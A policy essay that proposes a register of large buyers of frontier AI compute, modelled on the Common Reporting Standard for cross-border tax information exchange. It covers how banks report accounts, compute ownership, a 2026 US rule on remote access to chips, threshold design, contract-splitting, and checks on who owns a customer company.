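# Using the Common Reporting Standard's cross-border taxpayer matching as a model for registering buyers of frontier AI compute

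## What the tax exchange does and what a compute register needs

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is an international system for sharing tax information between governments. Participating governments require banks and other financial institutions to identify accounts held by foreign tax residents. Each year, the governments send the account details to the tax authorities of the countries where the holders are resident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, dates the standard to February 2014 in its *Consolidated text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025). Parrinello (2026) explains in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* that before then, a tax authority had to request such information and give grounds for suspecting the taxpayer. It therefore could not use requests to find evaders it did not already suspect. Under automatic exchange, tax authorities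 receive records in bulk without having to ask about a named person.

Governments have a similar difficulty tracking the computing power, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. A company that wants to train a leading AI model can buy chips in one country and rent more in two others, and no single government will necessarily know about all of them. A compute register might solve this problem. Firms that sell or rent out computing power would report their largest customers, much as banks report accounts, and governments would share the records. Such a register is still hypothetical, and whether the tax method could support it depends first on how that method works in an ordinary case.

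### One account, two countries

Suppose a resident of Spain opens a savings account with a bank in the United Kingdom. The bank asks the customer for a self-certification, a signed statement of where the customer is resident for tax. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), a valid form contains the customer's name, address, date of birth, signature, each country of tax residence, and a taxpayer identification number (TIN) for each reportable country. A TIN is the number a country gives a person or company for tax purposes, or the nearest equivalent. Countries that apply the newest version of the CRS, in force since January 2026, give the bank 90 days to collect a valid form. The bank also compares the form with the records from its anti-money-laundering checks. A customer who claims Spanish residence but gives a home address in France would have to explain the mismatch.

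The bank then reports the account to its own tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and has no dealings with Spain. In the version of the CRS that the Mauritius Revenue Authority publishes, the record includes the customer's name, address, country of residence, TIN, and date and place of birth, and shows whether the self-certification is valid. The record also includes the account's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from the sale of assets.

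HMRC sends the record to the Spanish tax authority. Nearly all such transfers rest on one multilateral tax convention and an administrative agreement under it, and every participating jurisdiction uses the same channel, the Common Transmission System, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*. Officials in Spain use the TIN to find the taxpayer in their own files and compare the record with the tax return. The method is effective mainly because the bank never saw that return and the taxpayer had no part in the bank's report, so a taxpayer who leaves the interest off the return contradicts a document that someone else wrote.

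Real records are often incomplete. HMRC's *IEIM402183*, a page of guidance for financial institutions, describes an account reportable to both Italy and Spain for which the bank has no Spanish TIN. The bank marks the self-certification as invalid but still reports the account to both countries, so Spain at least learns that the account exists. If the customer explains that they have only just moved to Spain and have no number yet, the bank can mark the self-certification as valid, and the explanation holds for 12 months.

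Accounts held by companies are harder to match to a taxpayer. A shell entity is a company with little or no business of its own that someone uses to hold assets or sign contracts for them. If the Spanish resident opens the account through a shell entity, the name and number on the form may identify only the entity. The CRS has rules for looking through some companies to the people who control them, but they work less well than the rules for individuals. Parrinello reports that tax authorities could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, while Denmark and Great Britain could match only 60% of the passive entities whose owners the banks should have reported.

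### From FATCA to a world standard

The CRS grew out of the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the US Congress passed in 2010. According to the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) *Summary of key FATCA provisions*, foreign financial institutions must report to the IRS any accounts held by US taxpayers or by foreign entities in which US taxpayers hold a substantial interest. Congress could not easily give orders to foreign banks, so it targeted their American income. *HIRE Act Imposes Broad New Reporting Requirements and Withholding Tax* (2010), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a 30% tax on most payments from US sources to foreign institutions. An institution could avoid the tax by agreeing to disclose its American customers or by turning American customers away.

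Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2011 the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, agreed only to consider automatic exchange on a voluntary basis. In September 2013 the G20 committed to automatic exchange as the new global standard and set mid-2014 as the date for settling the technical details (G20, 2013). In October 2014, 45 jurisdictions signed an agreement to start exchanging in 2017 (HMRC, *IEIM400080*).

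An OECD official said in International Tax Review's *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard* that governments and businesses had both pushed to base the CRS on FATCA. The drafters also borrowed from the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. The drafters left out FATCA's treatment of US citizens as tax residents wherever they live, and its withholding tax. Without that financial penalty, the CRS relies on political commitment and peer review.

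The United States never joined the CRS. *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes that the US Government Accountability Office studied the question and did not recommend joining. The US instead uses its own bilateral agreements under FATCA. Its absence would matter more for a compute register than it does for tax, because US firms would have to do most of the reporting.

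The standard has spread widely outside the United States. The OECD (2025) counted 116 jurisdictions that had begun exchanging, with 13 more committed to start by 2028. In 2024 they exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost EUR 13 trillion, or roughly EUR 76,000 per account. In 2025, Asian tax authorities received information on 76 million accounts worth EUR 4.1 trillion, according to RegFollower, a tax news service.

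Governments credit the exchange of tax information and related measures, such as voluntary disclosure programmes, with at least EUR 135 billion in extra revenue. That figure includes exchange on request, so it overstates what the CRS achieved alone. Better evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers linked records received from abroad to national tax data and, according to Parrinello, estimated that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of the country's offshore tax gap. Other countries may do worse. The OECD's Global Forum found that 97% of the 118 jurisdictions whose laws it examined had a legal framework fully or substantially in line with the standard, but only 68 of the 108 it reviewed for performance in practice were "On Track".

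### Training compute and who holds it

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, again and again, until the model does well on its training data. The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it, and a simple product gives an estimate:

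training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of their peak for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a buyer instead rents 2,500 chips from each of four sellers in four countries, the total is the same, but each seller sees only a quarter of it. The buyer would have to link the four sites or divide the work between them, which would take time and reduce efficiency. Even so, no single seller's records would show how much compute the buyer has.

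The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for monitoring compute, including that frontier AI requires it and that large clusters of chips are physical and so easier to detect than data or algorithms. It also reports that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, training compute would grow 64-fold in three years, about as long as the CRS took to go from adoption to its first exchanges. If a compute register took that long to set up, a threshold fixed at the outset would be wrong by the time it was in use.

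Ownership of the chips is highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which *AI Chip Owners* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and that all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, two of the things a government would most want to know about.

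A list of owners would also miss some of the most important users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware on which they train and run their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
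| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company's, with some cloud rental |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its own |

These estimates have wide margins, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. They also include all of a developer's chips, whatever their use. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. A large holding therefore shows that a company could train a frontier model, but not whether it is doing so.

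Several contracts may separate a chip from its final user. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it out again to its own customers. SpaceX, which builds data centres for its own AI work, now rents some of them to Anthropic and Google. Joint ventures or special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for a single project, own part of some large sites. These arrangements are not suspicious in themselves. Companies with no staff and one asset are normal in the data-centre business, so a compute seller cannot treat every such customer as a warning sign.

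Governments have their own reasons for wanting to know who ultimately uses the computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a regulator can learn only so much about how chips are used from their location and ownership, since data centres largely rent their capacity to paying customers. A 2023 White House plan to have cloud companies report such customers was meant to provide early warning. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* gave the example of a company in the Middle East that starts to build a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud. The reporting rule would in theory alert the US government. Researchers at Fudan University describe a US plan, reported in the press in March 2026, to make chip export licences depend on how much computing power a company meant to acquire. The administration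 withdrew the plan before formally issuing it, but such a rule could work only if someone added up each company's purchases.

### Millions of accounts, hundreds of buyers

A compute register would cover a much smaller population than the CRS does. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, that total was around 20 million at the end of 2025. The five developers in the table used about 6 million of them. With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the 90-day training run above, the remaining 14 million could support at most 1,400 further purchasers. The true number must be much lower, because large technology companies use much of the remainder for their own products, such as advertising and search. A few hundred is a fair guess, though the number would rise with the supply of chips unless the threshold rose too.

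A compute register would have few enough entries that officials could read every record and telephone the seller about any that looked odd, which nobody can do with the tax exchange's 171 million accounts. A tax authority that fails to match one record in ten to a taxpayer still collects most of the money, and the taxpayers it misses may come forward anyway for fear that it has found them. In a compute register, most of the large entries would be companies that everyone already knows about. Its value would lie in identifying the few purchasers who do not want to appear, so it might list 99% of purchasers correctly and still miss the only one that mattered. Some of these purchasers could spend a great deal on lawyers, intermediaries and shell entities to avoid being listed.

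Registering compute buyers most resembles the part of the tax system that deals with companies. In a sample of 16 countries that Parrinello describes, entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth, and about a quarter of all the wealth sat in shell companies. The high success rates of the CRS come from the other 97% of accounts, which belong directly to individuals, so those rates are a poor guide to how the method would perform on large corporate buyers of compute.

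Governments would also have to use compute records differently from account records. A tax authority can use a single account record by checking whether the taxpayer's return includes the interest it shows, but a contract for 2,500 chips means little until someone adds it to the same buyer's other contracts. Companies do not file an equivalent of the tax return that states the compute they control each year, though governments could require one. Governments could also compare the register with the number of chips that manufacturers have sold, a check that tax authorities lack for hidden bank deposits.

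No published proposal appears to apply the CRS to compute. The closest is probably *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposes that cloud firms check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. Later work has mostly drawn on anti-money-laundering rules too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the FATF as a model because its members apply common standards and review one another without a formal treaty, and *Beyond Training* (2026) draws lessons from financial transaction monitoring for overseeing AI models in use.

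Other proposals would track the chips themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a registry of chip transfers that could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It also describes an international agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips, which might give a register the kind of leverage that the withholding tax gave FATCA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chip makers report production and sales to an international body, which it compares to the groups of states that coordinate controls on nuclear and military exports.

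The anti-money-laundering model covers the customer check and the chip registries cover the hardware. Neither includes the central feature of the CRS, the routine transfer of named customer records from the seller's country to the buyer's. Designing a compute register on the tax model therefore requires research on tax administration for how countries exchange records, and research on compute for who sells what to whom.

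## Deciding who reports and which purchases count

The CRS works because banks, rather than taxpayers, write the reports. For decades some banks profited from customers who wanted secrecy. But few single accounts are worth much to a bank compared with the penalties for hiding them, and a customer who leaves will usually face the same questions at the next bank. A compute register would need reporters in a similar position. Chip makers, server resellers, cloud providers and data-centre operators could each report sales. Each knows something different about the buyer, but any of them may have far more money at stake in one customer than a bank does.

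### What each seller can see

Few companies design advanced AI chips, so a government could supervise them with little effort. Nvidia knows how many chips it ships and whom it invoices, but it may know little about who owns or controls the buyer. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one customer that was among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and another that changed its name after its Chinese parent was blacklisted.

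Chip makers also want to make the sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-east Asia, and US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of USD 12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. If chip makers had to report their large customers every year, the department would have had the sales figures without asking. But those figures would have shown only Megaspeed, not the Chinese companies that rented from it.

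Server makers and resellers learn the delivery address, which the chip maker may not know, but they lose track of the hardware once it arrives. Singapore's government has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. If a buyer lies about the destination, the reseller's record will be false. Resellers are also numerous and often small, which probably makes them the hardest of the four to supervise.

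A cloud provider knows the most about how a customer uses the chips. It usually charges by the chip and the hour, so its invoices already contain most of the figures a compute register would need, and it notices when a customer doubles its order. But when the customer is another cloud company reselling access, the provider has no record of the reseller's customers.

Some data-centre operators lease out only space and electricity. They may never learn which chips their tenants have installed, but they know how much power each tenant draws. Servers holding 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the threshold in a new US rule, use about one megawatt. An operator could therefore confirm that a large cluster exists and who pays the rent for it, even without knowing how fast it runs.

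Under the CRS, a bank does not normally report an account that belongs to another financial institution, because that institution reports on its own customers. A compute register could work the same way. Chip makers and resellers would report large sales to companies that use the chips themselves, and cloud providers would report the companies that rent from them. A sale from Nvidia to a cloud company would then not count twice. A cloud company outside the participating countries would not report to anyone, however, so the chip maker would have to report it as if it were the final user. Cloud providers owned by their largest customer are a separate problem, because that customer does not get its compute from an independent seller.

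### Earlier proposals and the rule for cloud providers

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers do the reporting. The US government would set a threshold for computing power and adjust it over time to cover frontier developers but exclude most other customers. Cloud firms would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over limits on chip sales, because a cloud firm can control how much computing power a customer uses and suspend the service at any time, while a chip maker can do neither after delivering a chip.

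In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. They argued that a provider could tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and estimate the computing power the run had used, largely from information the provider already held. A register on the tax model would require providers only to keep records. A compute seller would not have to decide whether its customer's model is dangerous, just as a bank under the CRS does not have to decide whether its customer has evaded tax.

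In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make part of this compulsory. US cloud firms and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on identifying cloud customers and one from October 2023 on AI.

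The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had issued no final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. He left in place the 2021 order, which he had issued in his first term, but no final rule appears to have followed.

Customer checks instead entered US policy as a condition for getting chips. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, created a preapproval scheme for foreign data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to hand over detailed information about their customers. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences to export some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions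 cover the buyer's procedures for checking its customers and keeping out unauthorised remote users. Under both schemes the government learns about a company's customers only if the company is part of an application.

### The US rule of November 2026

Under these measures, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia. The BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

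The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the bureau is collecting comments afterwards. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes the bureau as crediting the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

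The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese. Hardware exporters already knew this test from a similar licence requirement for chip shipments, which dates from November 2023. The BIS confirmed in May 2026 that that requirement still applied to subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and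 Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The figures for many chips can be added together.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the count covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers". Facilities are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit. It is less clear whether the 12,000,000 applies to each customer or to all customers from embargoed countries combined. Wiley's alert refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". On either reading,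 the count is limited to one data centre or linked group, so it excludes anything the same customer rents from an unrelated seller.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness if a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. Similarly, the CRS forbids a bank to rely on a self-certification that it knows, or has reason to know, is wrong. Under either standard, a seller who ignores a plain warning breaks the rule, but one who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies probably does not.

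If a data centre begins to serve such customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must apply for a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The BIS decides on applications case by case.

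Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. Sellers will find this exemption awkward to apply, because the same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model. To rely on it safely, a seller would have to know what its customer is running, which is more than any bank has to know about a deposit.

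A second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipments are exempt if the supplier reports them and the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan describes the reports as monthly.

A third part concerns the foundries and packaging firms that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. It builds on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and makes it harder for these firms to treat certain customers' chips as exempt from the strictest controls. Foundries could also be useful reporters for a compute register. Google designs its own AI chips, so most of its computing power would not appear in Nvidia's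 sales records, but the foundry that makes the chips knows how many it has produced.

### What sellers must find out, and what happens to it

For each large customer, a data centre in Malaysia now has to establish where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any part of the customer. It also has to know how much computing power the customer can reach across linked sites and whether the customer passes access on to others, and to notice when any of these facts change. These are most of the facts a compute register would need, so the rule removes one objection to a register, which is that sellers could not reasonably collect the information.

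However, the information mostly stays with the seller. Neither the rule's summary nor the law firms' notes describe a central register, a common format for customer records or any transfer to other governments. The BIS receives details of a foreign customer when someone applies for a licence. The monthly reports cover American companies in five countries, which are probably the buyers the US government worries about least. A customer from Britain or the United Arab Emirates could rent 100,000 chips in Japan without appearing in either the licence applications or the monthly reports.

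Chips that stay inside the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have covered many of the foreign companies that rent these chips. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track AI chips. Some lawmakers hope to attach export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

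Politically, the rule resembles FATCA more than the CRS, with access to American chips as the leverage instead of access to American payments. Countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing under the rule. Malaysia or Japan might come to want a list of who is renting large clusters on their territory, as other governments came to want FATCA-style records, but so far the governments concerned have mainly reacted to the pressure. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports the Malaysian position. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reports that Singapore is in talks with US authorities and that its government said it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

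Industry's formal objections are still to come, since the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as the main points to contest. It also disputes some of the rule's statements about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for customers from embargoed countries separate from everyone else's. If many operators do this and split those customers among unconnected sites, fewer data centres will reach the threshold, though the advice may be legally sensible.

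The commercial worry in South-east Asia is lost business. Malaysia has attracted nearly USD 100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny could slow the sector. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the US rule could end the region's data-centre boom. This objection is mostly about losing Chinese customers and waiting for licences, so it would apply much less to a register that recorded buyers without forbidding any sale.

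### How much computing power the threshold allows

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800 TPP. This is consistent with the BIS's January 2026 rule, which gives the H200, with the same processor and more memory, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s. It is also about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, or about 330 of Google's TPUv7s, which Epoch AI counts as 2.3 H100s each.

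The time that such a cluster needs for a training run does not depend on which of these chips it contains, because TPP already reflects their speed:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40% of peak, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 386 days and 10^26 FLOP after more than ten years. Developers can halve these times by training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. This doesn't change the TPP figure. The cluster then reaches 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months and 10^26 FLOP in a little over five years.

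This cluster is small by the standard of the leading developers, with about 0.04% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The BIS set the threshold to keep companies from embargoed countries away from advanced AI training, and a low figure suits that purpose. A register of frontier compute purchasers could use a much higher one. The training run described earlier, with 10,000 H100s for 90 days, needs 158,000,000 TPP, which is 13 times the BIS threshold.

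Other laws base their thresholds on the compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the November rule formally rescinded, would instead have let most buyers receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

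| Threshold | What it measures | Level | Equivalent in H100s | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, November 2026 | Computing power within a customer's reach | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 chips | Exporter or data centre |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Chips shipped to one buyer in a year | 26,900,000 TPP | 1,700 chips | Exporter |
| EU AI Act | Training of one model | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 chips for 29 days | Developer |
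| California's SB 53 | Training of one model | 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 chips for 290 days | Developer |
| CRS, older company accounts | Account balance | USD 250,000 | None | Bank |

A FLOP threshold comes closest to measuring what governments care about, but only the developer can apply it with confidence. If it trains in three clouds, no provider knows the total. The EU and Californian laws depend on developers to count their own training compute, much as tax authorities depended on taxpayers' own returns before automatic exchange. A compute register could provide the independent record that those laws lack. If a company had rented enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and declared no model, officials would have a reason to ask what it was doing.

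A hardware threshold is easier for a seller to apply, because the number of chips is in the contract. It works well for purchases, where the buyer keeps the chips for years, but less well for rentals, where time matters as much as quantity. Ten thousand H100s perform as many operations in 28 days as 760 do in a year. A rule that averaged a customer's use over the year would treat the two as equal, although only the larger cluster could produce a frontier model within months.

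The CRS reports each account's balance at the end of the year, which would be a poor method to copy. A customer that rented 10,000 chips from June to September would show a balance of zero in December. For a rental, a seller should report the most chips the customer held at any time in the year and the total chip-hours. Cloud providers need both figures for planning and billing.

The threshold would have to rise as chips improve, whatever unit it uses. Fewer than half as many B200s as H100s fit under the American threshold. A register that relied on an international agreement would need a way to change the threshold without renegotiating the whole agreement.

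### Three purchases below the threshold

The CRS exemption in the last row of the table shows how splitting can defeat a threshold. When a country joins the CRS, it may let banks ignore existing company accounts that hold no more than USD 250,000, until the balance rises above that amount. A bank must add together the accounts that its computer systems can link to the same company, including accounts at related banks, but it does not have to ask about accounts elsewhere. A company with USD 200,000 in each of three unrelated banks could therefore stay exempt at all of them. The damage is limited because the sums are modest and the exemption does not cover new company accounts, which have no minimum.

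An invented example shows the same problem for compute. A Singapore company owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands rents 5,000,000 TPP, about 316 H100s, from each of three unrelated sellers in Malaysia, Japan and Germany. Each contract is below the American rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so no seller needs a licence, even if a Chinese company turns out to own the holding company. Together the contracts exceed the threshold, at 15,000,000 TPP. If the customer could make the three sites work as one, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months.

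The rule on linked data centres would not cover this case if each seller had no reason to suspect the other two contracts, because it would not have "knowledge" of them. Training one model across three sites requires a connection between them, but the customer would set it up, and each seller would notice only heavy network traffic to an address abroad.

If the same threshold decides both when a seller must report and when a buyer matters, buyers can avoid it by splitting their purchases, wherever it is set. A customer would need at least 14 unrelated sellers to assemble 158,000,000 TPP without any contract above 12,000,000, which is inconvenient but probably manageable for a well-funded company. The register should therefore use two thresholds, a low one at which the seller reports a contract and a higher one at which the register flags the buyer's total. If sellers reported every contract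 of 1,000,000 TPP or more, all three contracts in the example would enter the register, and a customer who wanted to hide 158,000,000 TPP by splitting alone would need at least 159 contracts. Sellers would also have to add up a customer's separate contracts with the same corporate group, as banks do with accounts.

A lower reporting threshold means more work for sellers. The earlier ceiling of 1,400 purchasers beyond the five leading developers rises as the threshold falls:

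| Reporting threshold | H100s per customer | Maximum number of customers |
|---|---|---|
| 158,000,000 TPP | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 18,000 |
| 1,000,000 TPP | 63 | 220,000 |

The true numbers would again be far lower. Even 220,000 is about a thousandth of the number of accounts in the tax exchange. Officials could no longer read every record, but they could have a computer add up the totals and then read only the large ones themselves.

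The work per customer also looks manageable for the seller. At an assumed price of USD 2 per chip-hour, 63 H100s cost about USD 1.1 million a year. A customer who spends that much usually has a signed contract and a named contact, and has often passed a credit check. At the same price, a threshold of USD 250,000 a year would bring in customers with as few as 14 chips, including university laboratories and small start-ups, and governments would learn little about frontier AI from the extra reports.

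The heaviest part of the work would be tracing the customer's owners and keeping that information up to date, which large cloud companies would find much easier than small ones. In August, Wang (2026) already expected, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that controls on remote access would add to the compliance duties of cloud providers and data-centre operators in South-east Asia. Any seller that offers advanced chips abroad now has to ask about ownership, so sellers will have to do much of this work whether or not governments create a register. A register would also require them to ask every large customer the same questions, wherever it comes from, and to send in the answers once a year.

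## Establishing who the customer is and who controls it

Once a contract is large enough to report, the seller has to identify the customer. The name on the contract is easy to record but may reveal little about who will use the chips. The CRS contains a procedure for identifying the people who control a company, and a compute seller could copy most of the steps. However, banks only have to follow it for companies that earn mainly investment income, and few buyers of computing power do.

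### How a bank checks a company

The original text of the standard is an annex to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Standard for Automatic Exchange* (2014). When a company opens an account, the bank obtains a self-certification, just as it does from an individual. When an entity has no tax residence, the bank can use the address of its principal office instead, so a customer cannot escape the system by claiming to have no residence.

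The bank then checks the form against its other documents on the customer, which for a company might be a registration certificate, audited accounts or a credit report. A false form will pass if these documents agree with it, and a properly registered shell entity can usually supply documents that agree.

A compute seller may have better evidence than a bank, which rarely learns as much about where a company does its work. A cloud provider can see where the customer's engineers log in from and whose bank account pays the invoices. If a company claims to run its business from Singapore but all its engineers log in from Shenzhen, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

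The bank then classifies the company. It normally doesn't report a company that is a financial institution, because that institution reports on its own customers. Any other company is active if less than half of its income in the previous year was passive, such as interest and dividends, and less than half of its assets produce such income. A company that fails either condition is passive, unless it qualifies as active in another way. The bank needs a self-certification to classify the company unless its own files or public information show that the company is active or a financial institution. In either of those cases, the bank usually doesn't have to look for the company's owners.

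For a passive entity, the bank must identify the controlling persons, who are always natural persons. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, which includes the latest amendments, sets the order of the search. The bank first looks for people with an ownership interest. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025), a study of leaked bank records, gives the usual threshold as more than 25% of the shares. If nobody owns that much, the bank looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors. If it still finds nobody, it names a senior manager.

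Suppose a passive company in the British Virgin Islands has a Spanish owner with 60% of the shares, a French owner with 30% and a German owner with 10%. The Spanish and French tax authorities each receive a record, but the German authority doesn't, because the records cover only people who own more than 25% of the company. At most three people can own that much, so the list of reported owners is always short. But if four people owned 25% each, none of them would be on it.

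The bank can take the controlling persons' names from its anti-money-laundering files. It can rely on a self-certification from the company to establish where they live. Much of the information about the owner may therefore come from the company that the owner is using.

### What changed in 2026

Under the amended standard, banks must now report the role that makes someone a controlling person and whether the bank has a valid self-certification for them. Banks must also report the type of account, whether it is new, and how many people hold it jointly.

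One person may have several roles. The OECD gives the example of someone who owns 51% of a company and is also one of its senior managers. The bank reports only the ownership, because it comes first in the search order. For a trust, the bank reports every role. In both cases, the bank has to report a role only if anti-money-laundering rules require it to identify that role, so this part of the record may be blank in countries where those rules are weak.

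It would be useful for a compute register to record the role of each person it names. A record in the older format might name a woman in Singapore without showing whether she owned the company or ran it for a salary. If the record lists her as a senior manager, officials know that the seller did not find an owner. They could list every large purchaser without a named owner and investigate those first.

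The timing would need to be stricter for compute. A bank should normally have the self-certification on the day the account opens, but it has up to 90 days in special cases, such as a new company that is still waiting for its TIN. In that time, 10,000 H100s could finish the training run described earlier. A compute seller should therefore have the form before it gives the customer access, and it can insist on this because the customer wants the chips.

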